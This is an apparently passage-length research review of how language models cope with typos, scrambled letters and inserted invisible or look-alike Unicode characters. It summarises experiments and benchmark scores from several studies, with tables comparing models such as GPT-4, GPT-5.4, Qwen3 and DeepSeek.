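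Either memorisation or an unintended difference between the clean and damaged prompts would explain these results. In both cases, the scores at 5% probably exaggerate how badly the models misread a question with one or two typos, and the MMLU-CF scores are the better estimate.

### How the damage adds up

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* measured the effect of more typos on models with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers changed one character in 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the words, with 1,000 questions per test and three random draws. Keyboard errors gave misspellings such as "expkains", and swaps gave ones such as "porblem". Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of the four models on most of the tests, got these scores on GSM8K:

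| Share of words altered | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboard errors | 84.5% | 76.0% | 70.6% | 46.1% | 19.1% |
| Swaps | 84.5% | 69.2% | 56.9% | 33.8% | 16.3% |

Typos do more damage together than they would separately. Keyboard errors in 10% of the words cut the model's score to 84% of the original, errors in 20% cut it to 55%, and errors in 30% cut it to 23%. If each typo had its own fixed chance of spoiling an answer, whatever the state of the other words, the last two figures would be about 70% and 58%. This is probably because a model works out a damaged word from the clean ones around it, and each further typo removes some of that help.

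Zhuo and colleagues' results follow the same pattern under the much heavier damage of Typo-Method, with its four edits per word.

| Model | Clean | 30% of eligible words | 100% of eligible words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, non-thinking | 94.1% | 48.2% | 1.1% |

When every eligible word is altered, only numerals and very short words remain intact for the models to guess from, and both models lose far more than a threefold increase in damage would suggest. Edits within a word also compound, which may be why the four types of edit did so much more harm together than any of them did alone. A word with one wrong letter still resembles the original, but after a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion, it may resemble several other words just as closely.

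These figures are more useful for comparing conditions within an experiment than for predicting the loss in a new one. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested Llama-3.1-8B in three experiments on arithmetic problems with keyboard errors in 10% of the words. The model's score fell from 69.8% to 51.8% on 1,000 problems, from 69.4% to 64.2% on 500 and from 80% to 42% on 100. These losses of 18, 5 and 38 points differ by more than chance would explain, so details such as the prompt or the program that inserts the typos must have a large effect.

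### Typos that change the problem

A math problem might read, "A baker fills 12 boxes with 4 rolls each and then sells 15 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The baker makes 48 rolls and has 33 left. The answer is still 33 if the first sentence is mistyped as "A bakre fills 12 boxes with 4 rolls each and then sells 15 rplls." A reader can restore both words, and doesn't need "baker" to solve the problem.

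If the typist instead swaps the digits of 12, the baker fills 21 boxes, makes 84 rolls and has 69 left. Nothing in the text suggests that 21 is wrong. A model that answers 69 has correctly solved the problem it received, but the test counts this as an error. But if the typist swaps the digits of 15, the baker would have to sell 51 of 48 rolls, and a careful reader might suspect a typo and even guess what it was.

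*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* took GSM8K problems that a model had solved in their original form and swapped characters in 10% of the words. The answer became wrong in 77% of cases when a swap hit a numeral, compared with 33% otherwise, though the sample was small, with 237 answers from four models. Neither the share of damaged tokens nor the model's attention to them helped predict failures once the researchers accounted for whether a numeral had been hit.

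The typos in that comparison fell on random words. In a second experiment, the researchers chose which words to damage. They used GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added to each, and damaged either the part needed for the answer or an equally long piece of the irrelevant part. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they damaged the needed part and by 2.5 points when they damaged the irrelevant part. The second drop is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

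A typo does more harm when the rest of the text doesn't contain the same information. A number in an arithmetic problem usually appears only once and can't be inferred from the rest. Most ordinary words are easier to infer, though a few, such as "each" or "fewer", determine which calculation is needed. The importance of a name depends on the question. A problem about how many rolls a baker made can be solved without the baker's name, but in a question about the author of a little-known book, the title may be the only clue.

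However, damaged numerals can't explain all the errors. A third of the answers became wrong even though every numeral was intact, and Qwen3-30B lost half of its score under 30-Typo, which leaves numerals unchanged. In those cases the models failed to read words or to connect them.

### Differences between tests

The same researchers conclude that multi-step arithmetic suffers most from typos and that BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, is comparatively robust. That ranking depends on the measure, because a model that guesses still gets about half of the answers right on BoolQ. The same is true of PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks with two options per question. The robustness score, which corrects for guessing, gives another picture for Qwen3.5-9B with typos in 10% of the words:

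| Test | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swaps | Robustness score, keyboard | Robustness score, swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 80 | 83 |
| PIQA | 89.2% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 57 | 56 |
| HellaSwag | 86.3% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 72 | 75 |
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84 | 67 |

GSM8K is the most robust of the four tests to keyboard errors, and the same is true for the three other open models. PIQA is the least robust. Its questions are short and its two answers often differ in only a word or two, so the model may have little context for repairing a damaged word. BoolQ's longer passages tend to provide more context.

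Swaps lower scores much more than keyboard errors do on GSM8K, but about as much on the other three tests. Larger models show the same gap on GSM8K, where Llama-3.3-70B lost 1 point to keyboard errors and 13 to swaps, and GPT-4o lost 4 and 18. Swaps may damage numerals more often than keyboard errors do, which could explain the gap. If so, much of the large models' drop from swaps on GSM8K comes from losing information that no reader could recover.

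### Splits, spaces and other slips

Real typing errors also affect spaces. When *Brittlebench* merged words at a rate of 30%, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points and GPT-5 lost 3.8. When it split words at the same rate, they lost 1.9 and 3.6. Qwen3-32B barely changed in either case. Runs of up to ten extra spaces at random places lowered Opus's score by 6.5 points, more than the typos did, and GPT-5's by 4.5. Since no letters change, Opus presumably loses these points because the spaces break up words in a way that was rare in its training data.

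In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, the number of broken tokens predicted failure better than the three other measures the researchers tried. Across 4,160 questions that the models had answered correctly without typos, an increase of one standard deviation in that number nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer. But the share of damaged words ranged from 5 to 30%, and more typos produce more broken tokens, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of the tokens from that of the typos themselves.

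A smaller test provides evidence that fragmentation is not the only cause. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B text with simulated OCR mistakes, which broke up more tokens than swaps did. Its GSM8K score fell from 95% to 91% with OCR mistakes and to 79% with swaps. They suggest that the model had seen fragments like the OCR ones in training. Homophone errors, such as a speech recogniser writing "their" for "there", broke up no tokens and lowered the score by 2 points. Each score comes from 100 questions, so only the drop with swaps clearly exceeds noise.

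### Typing errors in Chinese

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested typing errors in Chinese using CMath, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. Llama-3.3-70B scored 94% on clean problems, 81% after swaps of neighbouring characters and 64% after "keyboard" errors. The last score is weak evidence of how the model handles real Chinese typos, because the researchers replaced characters with others that have nearby Unicode numbers. Most people type Chinese by sound and then pick a character from a list, so a typical typo is another character with the same pronunciation. A character with a nearby Unicode number may have an unrelated sound and meaning. One Chinese character also often carries as much meaning as an English word, so replacing it can remove more information than a wrong letter does in English.

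### Whether reasoning helps

The measurements provide no strong evidence that writing out its reasoning either greatly helps a model cope with typos or makes their effects worse. The written steps give the model a chance to correct a typo, but an early misreading could also spread through a long chain of them.

*Brittlebench* tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, extra spaces or missing function words, with and without a request to reason step by step. The damage lowered the average score from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it, so reasoning reduced the loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. The scores are higher than in the main table partly because this comparison left out questions where a program could not extract an answer from the model's response. If damaged questions more often led to answers in the wrong format, part of the loss in the main table comes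 from formatting rather than misreading.

GPT-5.4 gave less encouraging results in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. The researchers tested it with reasoning switched off and at a high setting, on 100 questions from each test and with one typo in 10% of the words:

| Test | Off: clean | Off: keyboard | Off: swaps | High: clean | High: keyboard | High: swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
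| BoolQ | 88% | 77% | 87% | 89% | 70% | 86% |
| PIQA | 95% | 79% | 88% | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 77% | 86% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 93% | 82% | 96% | 87% | 73% |

On average, keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. But with 400 questions per condition, the 5.4-point difference between these drops is only about two standard errors, and on PIQA the drop was half as large with reasoning. The researchers also describe the 14.7-point drop as the largest from keyboard errors in any model they tested, but Llama-3.1-8B dropped 14.6 points from a much lower starting score. That is a relative loss of 21%, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

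There is better evidence that reasoning doesn't reliably undo typos. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o scored 90% on clean GSM8K problems and 70% on problems with swaps. Suresh and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking-nano appeared to detect the typos in most of its reasoning traces but still lost 4.8 points. Noticing that a word is misspelled seems to be easier than using it correctly, and reasoning can't recover a numeral that a typo has changed into another plausible one.

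### Consequences outside question answering

A typo may also reappear in what the model writes. In *Brittlebench*, typos, spacing errors and similar word-level damage reduced Qwen3-32B's average score on the HumanEval programming exercises from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the damage into their code. If the prompt split the name "number" in two, the program contained "numbe r" and failed to run, even when its logic was right. The risk is smaller when someone asks a chatbot for code in a badly typed sentence, as long as any code they paste in is intact. A misspelled variable name can be a real bug that the model should point out, or a name that the rest of the program depends on.

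Most of these experiments use artificial errors, but Suresh and colleagues also tested real speech recognition errors. They used Spoken-SQuAD, a set of questions about passages that a program transcribed from speech, with misspelled names, split words and words replaced by similar-sounding ones. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the expected answer to 60.0% of the questions with the original passages and 49.5% with the transcripts. This loss was larger than with simulated homophones, partly because the model was smaller, the transcripts contained several kinds of error at once, and the answer had to match the expected wording exactly. Transcripts of meetings and customer service calls contain the same kinds of mistakes.

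Typos can also undermine a system that decides when to trust a model. Such a system may accept an answer if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold and pass the rest to a person. Suppose its developer tests it on clean text, finds that 95% of the answers above a confidence of 0.9 are right, and sets the threshold there. If typos make the model wrong more often but no less confident, the system will accept more wrong answers. In the study of French text, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy usually grew as the text became more damaged, but this could mean the models became either too confident or too cautious. A developer would therefore need to check the threshold on messy text from real users.

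A ranking of models on clean text may not hold for messy text. *Brittlebench* ranked its six open-weight models on each test before and after each type of damage. Typos left the order broadly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. Someone choosing between two models with nearly equal scores would therefore benefit from comparing them on text with typos too.

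### Have the strongest models outgrown the problem?

Some language models arguably cope well with ordinary typing errors. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 4.3 points on text in which about half the words contained typos, and people rarely type that badly. GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 4 points on arithmetic with keyboard errors and an average of 5.0 points across four tests with swaps. Qwen3.5-9B lost 16.7 points with the same swaps. Some of the remaining loss comes from damaged numerals rather than from a weakness in the model.

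But GPT-5.4 also lost 11 points on BoolQ and 16 on PIQA, which depend much less on numerals, when one word in ten had a single wrong letter. DeepSeek-Reasoner lost nearly 20 points under 30-Typo even though every numeral was intact. People seldom type that badly, but the result shows that a strong reasoning model can misread text even when the remaining words are clean.

Relative drops in score can also understate how much typos matter to someone who relies on a model that is nearly always right. GPT-5.4 without reasoning kept 90% of its average score under keyboard errors, but its share of wrong answers doubled, from 9.2% to 18.5%. In the less damaging comparison above, the share of wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning rose by about a third, from 7.0% to 9.4%.

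The evidence suggests that strong models usually understand text with typos but answer incorrectly more often because of them. The size of this effect is uncertain. GPT-5.4's scores rest on 100 questions per test, and Opus lost less than half as many points as GPT-5.4 did to keyboard errors, even though Opus's questions contained far more of them. Differences in the tests and in the programs that insert typos may account for some of that gap. The comparisons include no models newer than GPT-5.4, and among the English results, only those from speech transcripts involve errors that arose in actual use.

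## Scrambled letters

Most typos add, remove or replace a letter. Scrambling keeps every letter of a word and changes only the order, so it can make a text look much worse than typos do while destroying less of it. Researchers distinguish three degrees:

| Letters that move | "computer" may become | Possible orders | Shortest word it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner letters only | cetupmor | 720 | 4 letters |
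| All but the first | cretupmo | 5,040 | 3 letters |
| All letters | tmoreupc | 40,320 | 2 letters |

### How people read scrambled words

In September 2003, a passage written in scrambled words spread across the internet. It claimed that research at Cambridge University had shown that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Nobody at Cambridge had done such research, though the passage may go back to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. Internet users named the effect typoglycemia.

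The claim is wrong, and the passage is easy to read for other reasons. Its words of under four letters can't change under the rule, and words that short make up about 44% of all words in a large sample of British English (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025, *Typoglycemia under the Hood*). Many of the longer words have only two neighbouring letters swapped, as in "wrod". "Cetupmor" and "comptuer" both follow the rule, but "cetupmor" is much harder to read.

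Experiments suggest that people register which letters a word contains more reliably than where each letter stands, though the order still matters. In 1958, Jerome Bruner and Donald O'Dowd timed how quickly people identified words with two letters switched. People were slowest when the switch was at the beginning of the word, faster when it was at the end and fastest when it was in the middle. In later studies, people saw a misspelling just before the real word. "Jugde" helped them recognise "judge", but "jupfe" didn't, and swaps of neighbouring letters helped more than swaps of distant ones.

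### Words that share their letters

A reader who knows English can undo most scrambling, because few words have exactly the same letters as another word. Two words collide if scrambling can turn both into the same string. A program can find collisions by alphabetizing the movable letters of each word and looking for matches. If the first and last letters stay fixed, "form" and "from" both become "form". If all letters can move, "listen" and "silent" both become "eilnst".

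Sperduti and Moreo counted collisions this way in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of text and speech. It contains 1,094,782 distinct words, including names and misspellings. Only 1,372 of them (about 0.1%) collide when the inner letters are scrambled, and 13,904 (about 1.3%) collide when all the letters are.

The small percentages understate how often collisions occur in running text, because some of the colliding words are very common. The 13,904 words appear 2,567 times each on average, or nearly 36 million times in total. So when all letters can move, more than a third of the words on a page have the same letters as at least one other word. For the mild form, the same calculation gives about 2.5%. Many of these other words are rare, though. "With" collides with "whit", for example, but a reader who always chose "with" would almost never be wrong.

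Sperduti and Moreo used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills gaps in sentences, to test whether context settles the remaining cases. They hid each colliding word, left the rest of the sentence clean, and checked whether BERT rated the original word as more likely than the words it collides with. It did in 96.6% of cases for the mild form and 97.0% for full scrambling. Some of this success comes from pairs in which one word is much more common, like "with" and "whit", but BERT also did well when the right answer was the rarer word. It correctly ranked "form" above "from" 99.7% of the time and "cloud" above "could" 99.9% of the time.

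The failures mostly involve anagram pairs that fit similar sentences or include a rare word. BERT chose correctly for only 39.1% of the sentences with "spectre" (an anagram of "sceptre") and 31.3% of those with "premiss" (an anagram of "impress"). Some sentences are ambiguous. In "could you give me your number there?", BERT preferred "three" to "there", and a person might too.

If a third of the words are ambiguous and context resolves 97% of those, a reader would get about one word in a hundred wrong. This estimate is optimistic for fully scrambled text, because the neighbouring words are scrambled too.

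### Training on scrambled text

Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia to see how much the lost letter order matters. The first received clean text, the second received text with the inner letters of each word sorted alphabetically, and the third received text with all the letters of each word sorted alphabetically. The sorting applied only to words of four or more letters. After 500,000 training steps, the models averaged 71.2%, 67.5% and 69.4%, respectively, on eight language tests from the GLUE collection.

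With four times as much training, the second model reached 70.9%, while the third stayed at 69.4%. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting only a word's inner letters hides information, while sorting all its letters destroys some. The averages support this only weakly, since they differ by 1.5 points and the third model was ahead at first. A test of whether sentences are grammatical gives clearer support. On a scale where 0 means guessing, the clean model scored 0.195, the second model reached at most 0.165, and the third never passed 0.083. Full sorting breaks up endings such as "-ing" and "-ed", which may be why scores fell most on grammar.

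Sorting always gives a word the same new spelling, so "people" became "pelope" throughout the second model's training text, and the model could learn "pelope" like any other word. These models therefore did not learn to read scrambled words in general. The experiment measures the effect of collisions, where different words end up with the same spelling. A chatbot that receives randomly scrambled text has a harder task, because it may never have seen a particular scramble before.

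### Letters or context

In *Word Form Matters*, Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025) found that context contributes very little to how models process scrambled words internally. They scrambled the inner letters of words with at least ten letters, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and gave them to three Llama models. At each layer, they compared the model's vector at the end of the scrambled word with its vector for the intact word. When a quarter of the inner letters were out of order, the two vectors were nearly the same by the last layer. When all of the inner letters were out of order, the similarity reached only about 0.5, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Replacing all the other words in the sentence with blanks hardly changed the results.

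This seems to conflict with the BERT test, where success depended entirely on context. But a ten-letter word rarely has an anagram, so its letters are usually enough to identify it. Context matters for words like "form", which has the same letters as "from", but Chenxi Wang and colleagues excluded such words. Llama models also process text from left to right, so the vector at a scrambled word can't contain any information from the words after it. If a model determines a word's meaning only after processing the rest of the sentence, this measurement would miss it.

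### GPT-4 and the other models of 2023

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) provided the first striking evidence that a chatbot can read fully scrambled text. They scrambled the dialogues in DREAM, a set of multiple-choice questions about dialogues, but left the questions and options unchanged. As a lower bound, they also replaced the letters of each dialogue with random ones, so that a model could use only the question, the options and any numerals.

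| Model | Clean | Inner letters scrambled | All but the first scrambled | All letters scrambled | Random letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 96.4% | 93.7% | 87.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.5% | 83.9% | 71.8% | 45.6% | 26.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 93.3% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 54.3% | 47.9% |

Scrambling only the inner letters of each word, as in the internet passage about typoglycemia, barely affected GPT-4's score. When all the letters in each word were scrambled, GPT-4 lost 9.3 points, while GPT-3.5 lost about half its score. The last column shows that GPT-4 was using the scrambled dialogue, because its score without the dialogue would have been 46.5%.

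Llama-2-70B appears to do better than GPT-3.5 on fully scrambled text, but most of its score comes from guessing well. Cao and colleagues correct for this as Hwang and colleagues do in their robustness score, but subtract the score with random letters instead of the chance level. By that measure, GPT-4 kept 82% of what it gained from reading the dialogue, GPT-3.5 kept 29% and Llama-2-70B kept 14%. The figure for GPT-3.5 is rough because its 26.1% score is below the level of blind guessing among three options, perhaps because the model sometimes declined to choose.

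Cao and colleagues were also concerned that models might have memorised the test material, so they repeated the experiment with questions about news from March to August 2023. GPT-4 scored 97.7% with clean news sentences and 93.4% with fully scrambled ones. When they asked the models to write out the original sentences, GPT-4 reduced the edit distance (the number of single-letter changes separating a text from the original) by 96% and GPT-3.5 reduced it by 78%. Llama-2-70B's sentences were further from the originals than the scrambled text was.

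Only full scrambling can change words like "of" or "to", so the three degrees of scrambling affect different numbers of words. To compare letter positions fairly, Cao and colleagues used words of four or more letters and always kept two letters in place. The models generally did best when these were the first and last letters, worse when they included only the first, worse still when they included only the last, and worst when both were chosen at random. This agrees with what Bruner and O'Dowd found in people.

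### Arithmetic with every word scrambled

Two years later, several models could do what only GPT-4 had done. Zhuo and colleagues scrambled words in the GSM8K arithmetic problems with their Shuffle-Method, which puts all letters of a word into random order. The percentages at the top of the table are shares of the eligible words, those with more than two letters.

| Model | Clean | 30% | 70% | 100% |
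| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 91.9% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 87.5% | 84.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 94.8% | 85.7% | 76.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 91.8% | 88.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | 95.8% | 83.0% | 70.7% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 79.8% | 57.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 93.2% | 67.0% | 37.1% | 14.0% |
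| Qwen3-0.6B, non-thinking | 59.0% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 0.8% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only 4 points on scrambled problems that most people would struggle to read. At the same strength, Typo-Method cut its score to 16.0%. Qwen3-30B without thinking scored 40.7% on fully scrambled problems and 1.1% on fully mistyped ones. This is good evidence that losing letters harms a model more than losing their order. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the way these models encode position also helps, since the letters of a scrambled word stay close together.

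Large and small models differ far more on scrambled text than on clean text. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B are less than 2 points apart on clean GSM8K problems and 58 points apart on fully scrambled ones. GSM8K has been public since 2021 and scrambling leaves the numerals intact, so a large model might recognise some problems from their numbers. GPT-4's results on fresh news make it unlikely that memory explains the whole effect, but GPT-4 is a different model and the news task is easier.

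Thinking mode raised Qwen3-235B's score by 12 points when 70% of the eligible words were scrambled, but lowered it by 14 when all of them were. The smaller Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. The drop may occur because the model reaches its output limit while trying to decode the text, and counting unfinished answers would test this. Long reasoning can't be the whole cause, because DeepSeek-Reasoner also reasons at length and had no such drop.

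### Longer scrambled problems

Zhuo and colleagues also tested whether length matters. They put a story in front of each problem about a girl at an arcade who has to solve it before the staff will switch on her game. The story came in three lengths and contained nothing useful for the answer. They report that Qwen3-30B, without thinking, did as well or better on the longer scrambled problems. Their own scores contradict this:

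| Share of eligible words scrambled | No story | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 71.6% | 77.3% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 67.2% | 68.3% | 66.4% |
| 70% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| 100% | 40.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The statement holds for the first three rows. In the last row, accuracy falls from 40.7% to about 1%, and Zhuo and colleagues don't explain why. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because the short story has only about 50 words and does as much harm as the long one. The fall may be an error. The same results give 3.5% for clean problems with the medium story, which is almost certainly a misprint, because the scores with the short and long stories are 93.6% and 93.2%.

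The fall could also be real, because a model may not be able to tell where the problem starts when every word of both story and problem is scrambled. Cao and colleagues' results make this worth taking seriously. Scrambling hurt GPT-4 more on the DREAM dialogues than on single news sentences, and the other models fell further behind GPT-4 on the dialogues. But dialogues also require more understanding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Until someone repeats the experiment, high scores on short scrambled problems are weak evidence that a model could read a fully scrambled page.

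### Where scrambling can't be undone

All these tests use common words in meaningful sentences, which is the easiest case. An anagram puzzle provides no sentence for context. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a task that gives a model a single scrambled word, such as "ormf". Both "form" and "from" are correct, so a test that accepts only one would sometimes mark a valid answer wrong.

Scrambled names are difficult to restore because the context often gives few clues. Ronald and Roland contain the same letters and share their first and last, and "I had lunch with Ronald" makes equally good sense with either name. A famous name is easier. Cao and colleagues print a news item about a golf tournament in which "oJn amRh" stands for Jon Rahm, and GPT-4 restored it. The capitals help here because they show which letter came first in each word, but they don't help with abbreviations, where every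 letter is a capital. In an item about a baby formula recall, GPT-4 had to turn "ADF" back into "FDA", and only the subject of the item showed that the American food regulator was meant.

Scrambled digits are as hard to restore as mistyped ones. Cao and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues left numerals alone, so the high arithmetic scores don't measure how well models handle scrambled digits. Even with intact numerals, GPT-4's score on DREAM's arithmetic questions fell from 76.1% to 45.7% under full scrambling, much more than on other types of question. The scores cover only about 46 questions, but the drop is large. GPT-4 fell only from 66.9% to 64.2% on a set of algebra problems, with clean worked examples in the prompt. The drop on DREAM may be larger because speakers in a dialogue can give prices and times in words, which scrambling does affect.

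Models can get rare words wrong even when they know them. A model may unscramble "sceptre" as "spectre" because both are real words and the result looks fine. If the model doesn't know the word, as might happen with a new product name, it can recover the letters but cannot confirm their order.

Understanding a scrambled text is also easier than restoring it exactly. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), which covers expressions whose characters have only one correct order, reports that models often explained what a scrambled expression meant but failed to restore that order. That is good enough for a summary, but not for recovering a quotation, an address or a password.

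Computer code requires exact spelling. In Python, the keyword "def" introduces a function, and a model could probably recognise "fed" as a scrambled "def" from its position in the line. Variable names are harder, because programmers invent them. A game might store the number of victories in a variable called "won" and the current time in one called "now". If both appear as "onw", the model has to work out from the calculation which one belongs on each line, and sometimes the code would run with either.

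## Invisible and look-alike characters

Language models often cope worse with inserted invisible characters than with scrambled words, even though the invisible characters leave every letter in place. Llama-3.1-70B solved 35.8% of the GSM8K problems when every eligible word was scrambled, but only 10.0% when an invisible character followed each visible one. Look-alike characters cause a different problem, because the model receives an unfamiliar character in place of the letter or digit that a person sees.

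### Why Unicode has invisible characters

Invisible characters control how the visible text around them looks or behaves. Persian letters normally join within a word, and a zero-width non-joiner keeps two of them apart where the spelling requires it. A zero-width joiner can combine several emoji into one, such as a man, a woman and a girl into a family. Thai is written without spaces between words, so a writer can insert zero-width spaces to mark where a line may break.

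PrivacyTools' *Zero-width space* describes a more everyday use, which is to put an invisible character between the colon and the bracket in ":)" so that some programs don't turn it into an emoji. A character that forbids line breaks is a better choice than a zero-width space, which would allow a break between the two.

Besides their use with emoji, variation selectors can specify variant forms of Chinese characters, which matter in some Japanese family names. Ordinary Latin letters have no such variants, so a selector after one normally has no visible effect.

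### What selectors do to a sentence

"He has two dogs." has 16 characters, counting the spaces and the full stop. A typical tokenizer turns it into five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. UCC-Inj puts one, two or three randomly chosen selectors after every character:

| Selectors per character | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code points | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| Bytes, on average | 16 | 79 | 142 | 205 |
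| Tokens, if each selector is one token | 5 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| Share of code points that carry meaning | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The first version of *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) counts one token per selector, so "the" becomes six tokens under 1-Inj. A tokenizer that splits selectors into bytes makes the input even longer.

### Scores on arithmetic and programming

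These are the GSM8K scores of three models under UCC-Inj:

| Model | Clean | 1-Inj | 2-Inj | 3-Inj |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, non-thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner solved seven problems in ten when invisible selectors made up three quarters of the characters, while Llama-3.1-70B solved only one in ten when they made up half. Llama apparently can't ignore the selectors. Receiving single letters as tokens doesn't explain its low score, because it scored 88.3% on clean text in that form.

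Zhuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek and Qwen3-235B through the developers' online services and the other models on their own computers. A service could clean the text before the model receives it, which would make the model look more robust than it is. But DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell with each additional selector, so its service can't have removed them all.

Larger models generally did better, but Qwen3-14B scored below the 8B and 4B models. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-235B scored 66.3% under 1-Inj, 23 points more than Qwen3-30B, although their scores on clean input were less than a point apart.

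Thinking mode raised Qwen3-235B's score from 66.3% to 79.8% under 1-Inj and from 19.9% to 36.6% under 3-Inj. It raised Qwen3-30B's score to 57.5% under 1-Inj but didn't help under 3-Inj. Both models had done worse in thinking mode when every eligible word was scrambled. Long reasoning may help more with selectors because there is only one correct way to remove them, while a scrambled word can lead to many guesses.

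The first version of the paper also used 100 programming problems from Luogu, a Chinese website that checks submitted programs automatically. The models had to write their solutions in C++, and got these scores:

| Model | Clean | 1-Inj | 2-Inj | 3-Inj |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 60.8 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 51.5 | 49.0 | 35.3 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 55.7 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
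| Qwen3-30B, non-thinking | 34.2 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

With one selector per character, Qwen3-235B in thinking mode kept 83% of its clean score on GSM8K but only 41% on Luogu. Programming problems tend to be longer and to specify exact limits and formats, so there is more to misread. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-Chat kept a larger share of its score on Luogu (95%) than on GSM8K (85%). With only 100 problems, small differences, such as 23.0 versus 24.0, aren't meaningful.

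### What makes the noise harder to ignore

The variety of the selectors seems to matter more than their number. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% on GSM8K when all the inserted characters were the same selector, and 2.2% when they came from the full set of 256. Of the three strengths, only 3-Inj gives scores as low as 2.2%, so the comparison probably used three selectors per character. If so, three copies of one selector did less harm than one random selector per character, which lowered the score to 43.4%.

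A repeated selector is probably easier to recognise as noise because it appears throughout the input. In a problem of 250 characters, 1-Inj adds 250 selectors, so each of the 256 kinds appears about once on average. The model therefore sees little repetition that could help it infer that the selectors are meaningless.

Irregular spacing can also lower accuracy. Qwen3-30B scored 43.4% with exactly one selector after each character and 25.8% with zero, one or two at random, although the average number is the same. (These figures follow the paper's table; its discussion swaps them.) At an average of two selectors per character, the model scored 4.7% with a fixed number and 5.5% with a random one. The difference was probably small because accuracy was already so low.

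Length has a large effect too. Zhuo and colleagues put the story about the girl at the arcade in front of each problem and added selectors to both. Qwen3-30B's scores were:

| Length of the story | None | About 50 words | About 90 words | About 210 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-thinking, clean | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Non-thinking, 1-Inj | 43.4% | 37.0% | 28.9% | 5.2% |
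| Thinking, 1-Inj | 57.5% | 56.6% | 44.5% | 22.3% |

The clean scores hardly change, so the story itself doesn't distract the model. A model that copes with a noisy question of a few sentences may therefore fail on a noisy page, even at the same noise density.

Length may also help explain why Qwen3-30B did much better on a Chinese translation of GSM8K than on the English original. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that each Chinese character carries more information than a letter. "He has two dogs." takes six characters in Chinese, including the full stop, so 1-Inj adds six selectors instead of 16. Since many Chinese words have one or two characters, the selectors also break up fewer words. The instruction before the problem was in Chinese, which may have given the Chinese version a further advantage.

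### Visible noise and the letter A

Visible noise generally did more harm than invisible noise. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted an asterisk instead of a selector, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell about as far as with random selectors from the full set, and much further than with one repeated selector. An asterisk can mean multiplication or mark bold text, so a model may have more trouble ignoring it.

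The model scored only 3.2% with one letter A after every character but, surprisingly, did better with two.

Zhuo and colleagues found that the tokenizer often merged the inserted A with a neighbouring letter. The word "the" becomes "tAhAeA", which a tokenizer might split into "t", "Ah", "Ae" and "A". The h and the e each share a token with noise, like the l in "worlxd", so the model can't skip the noise without also skipping the letter.

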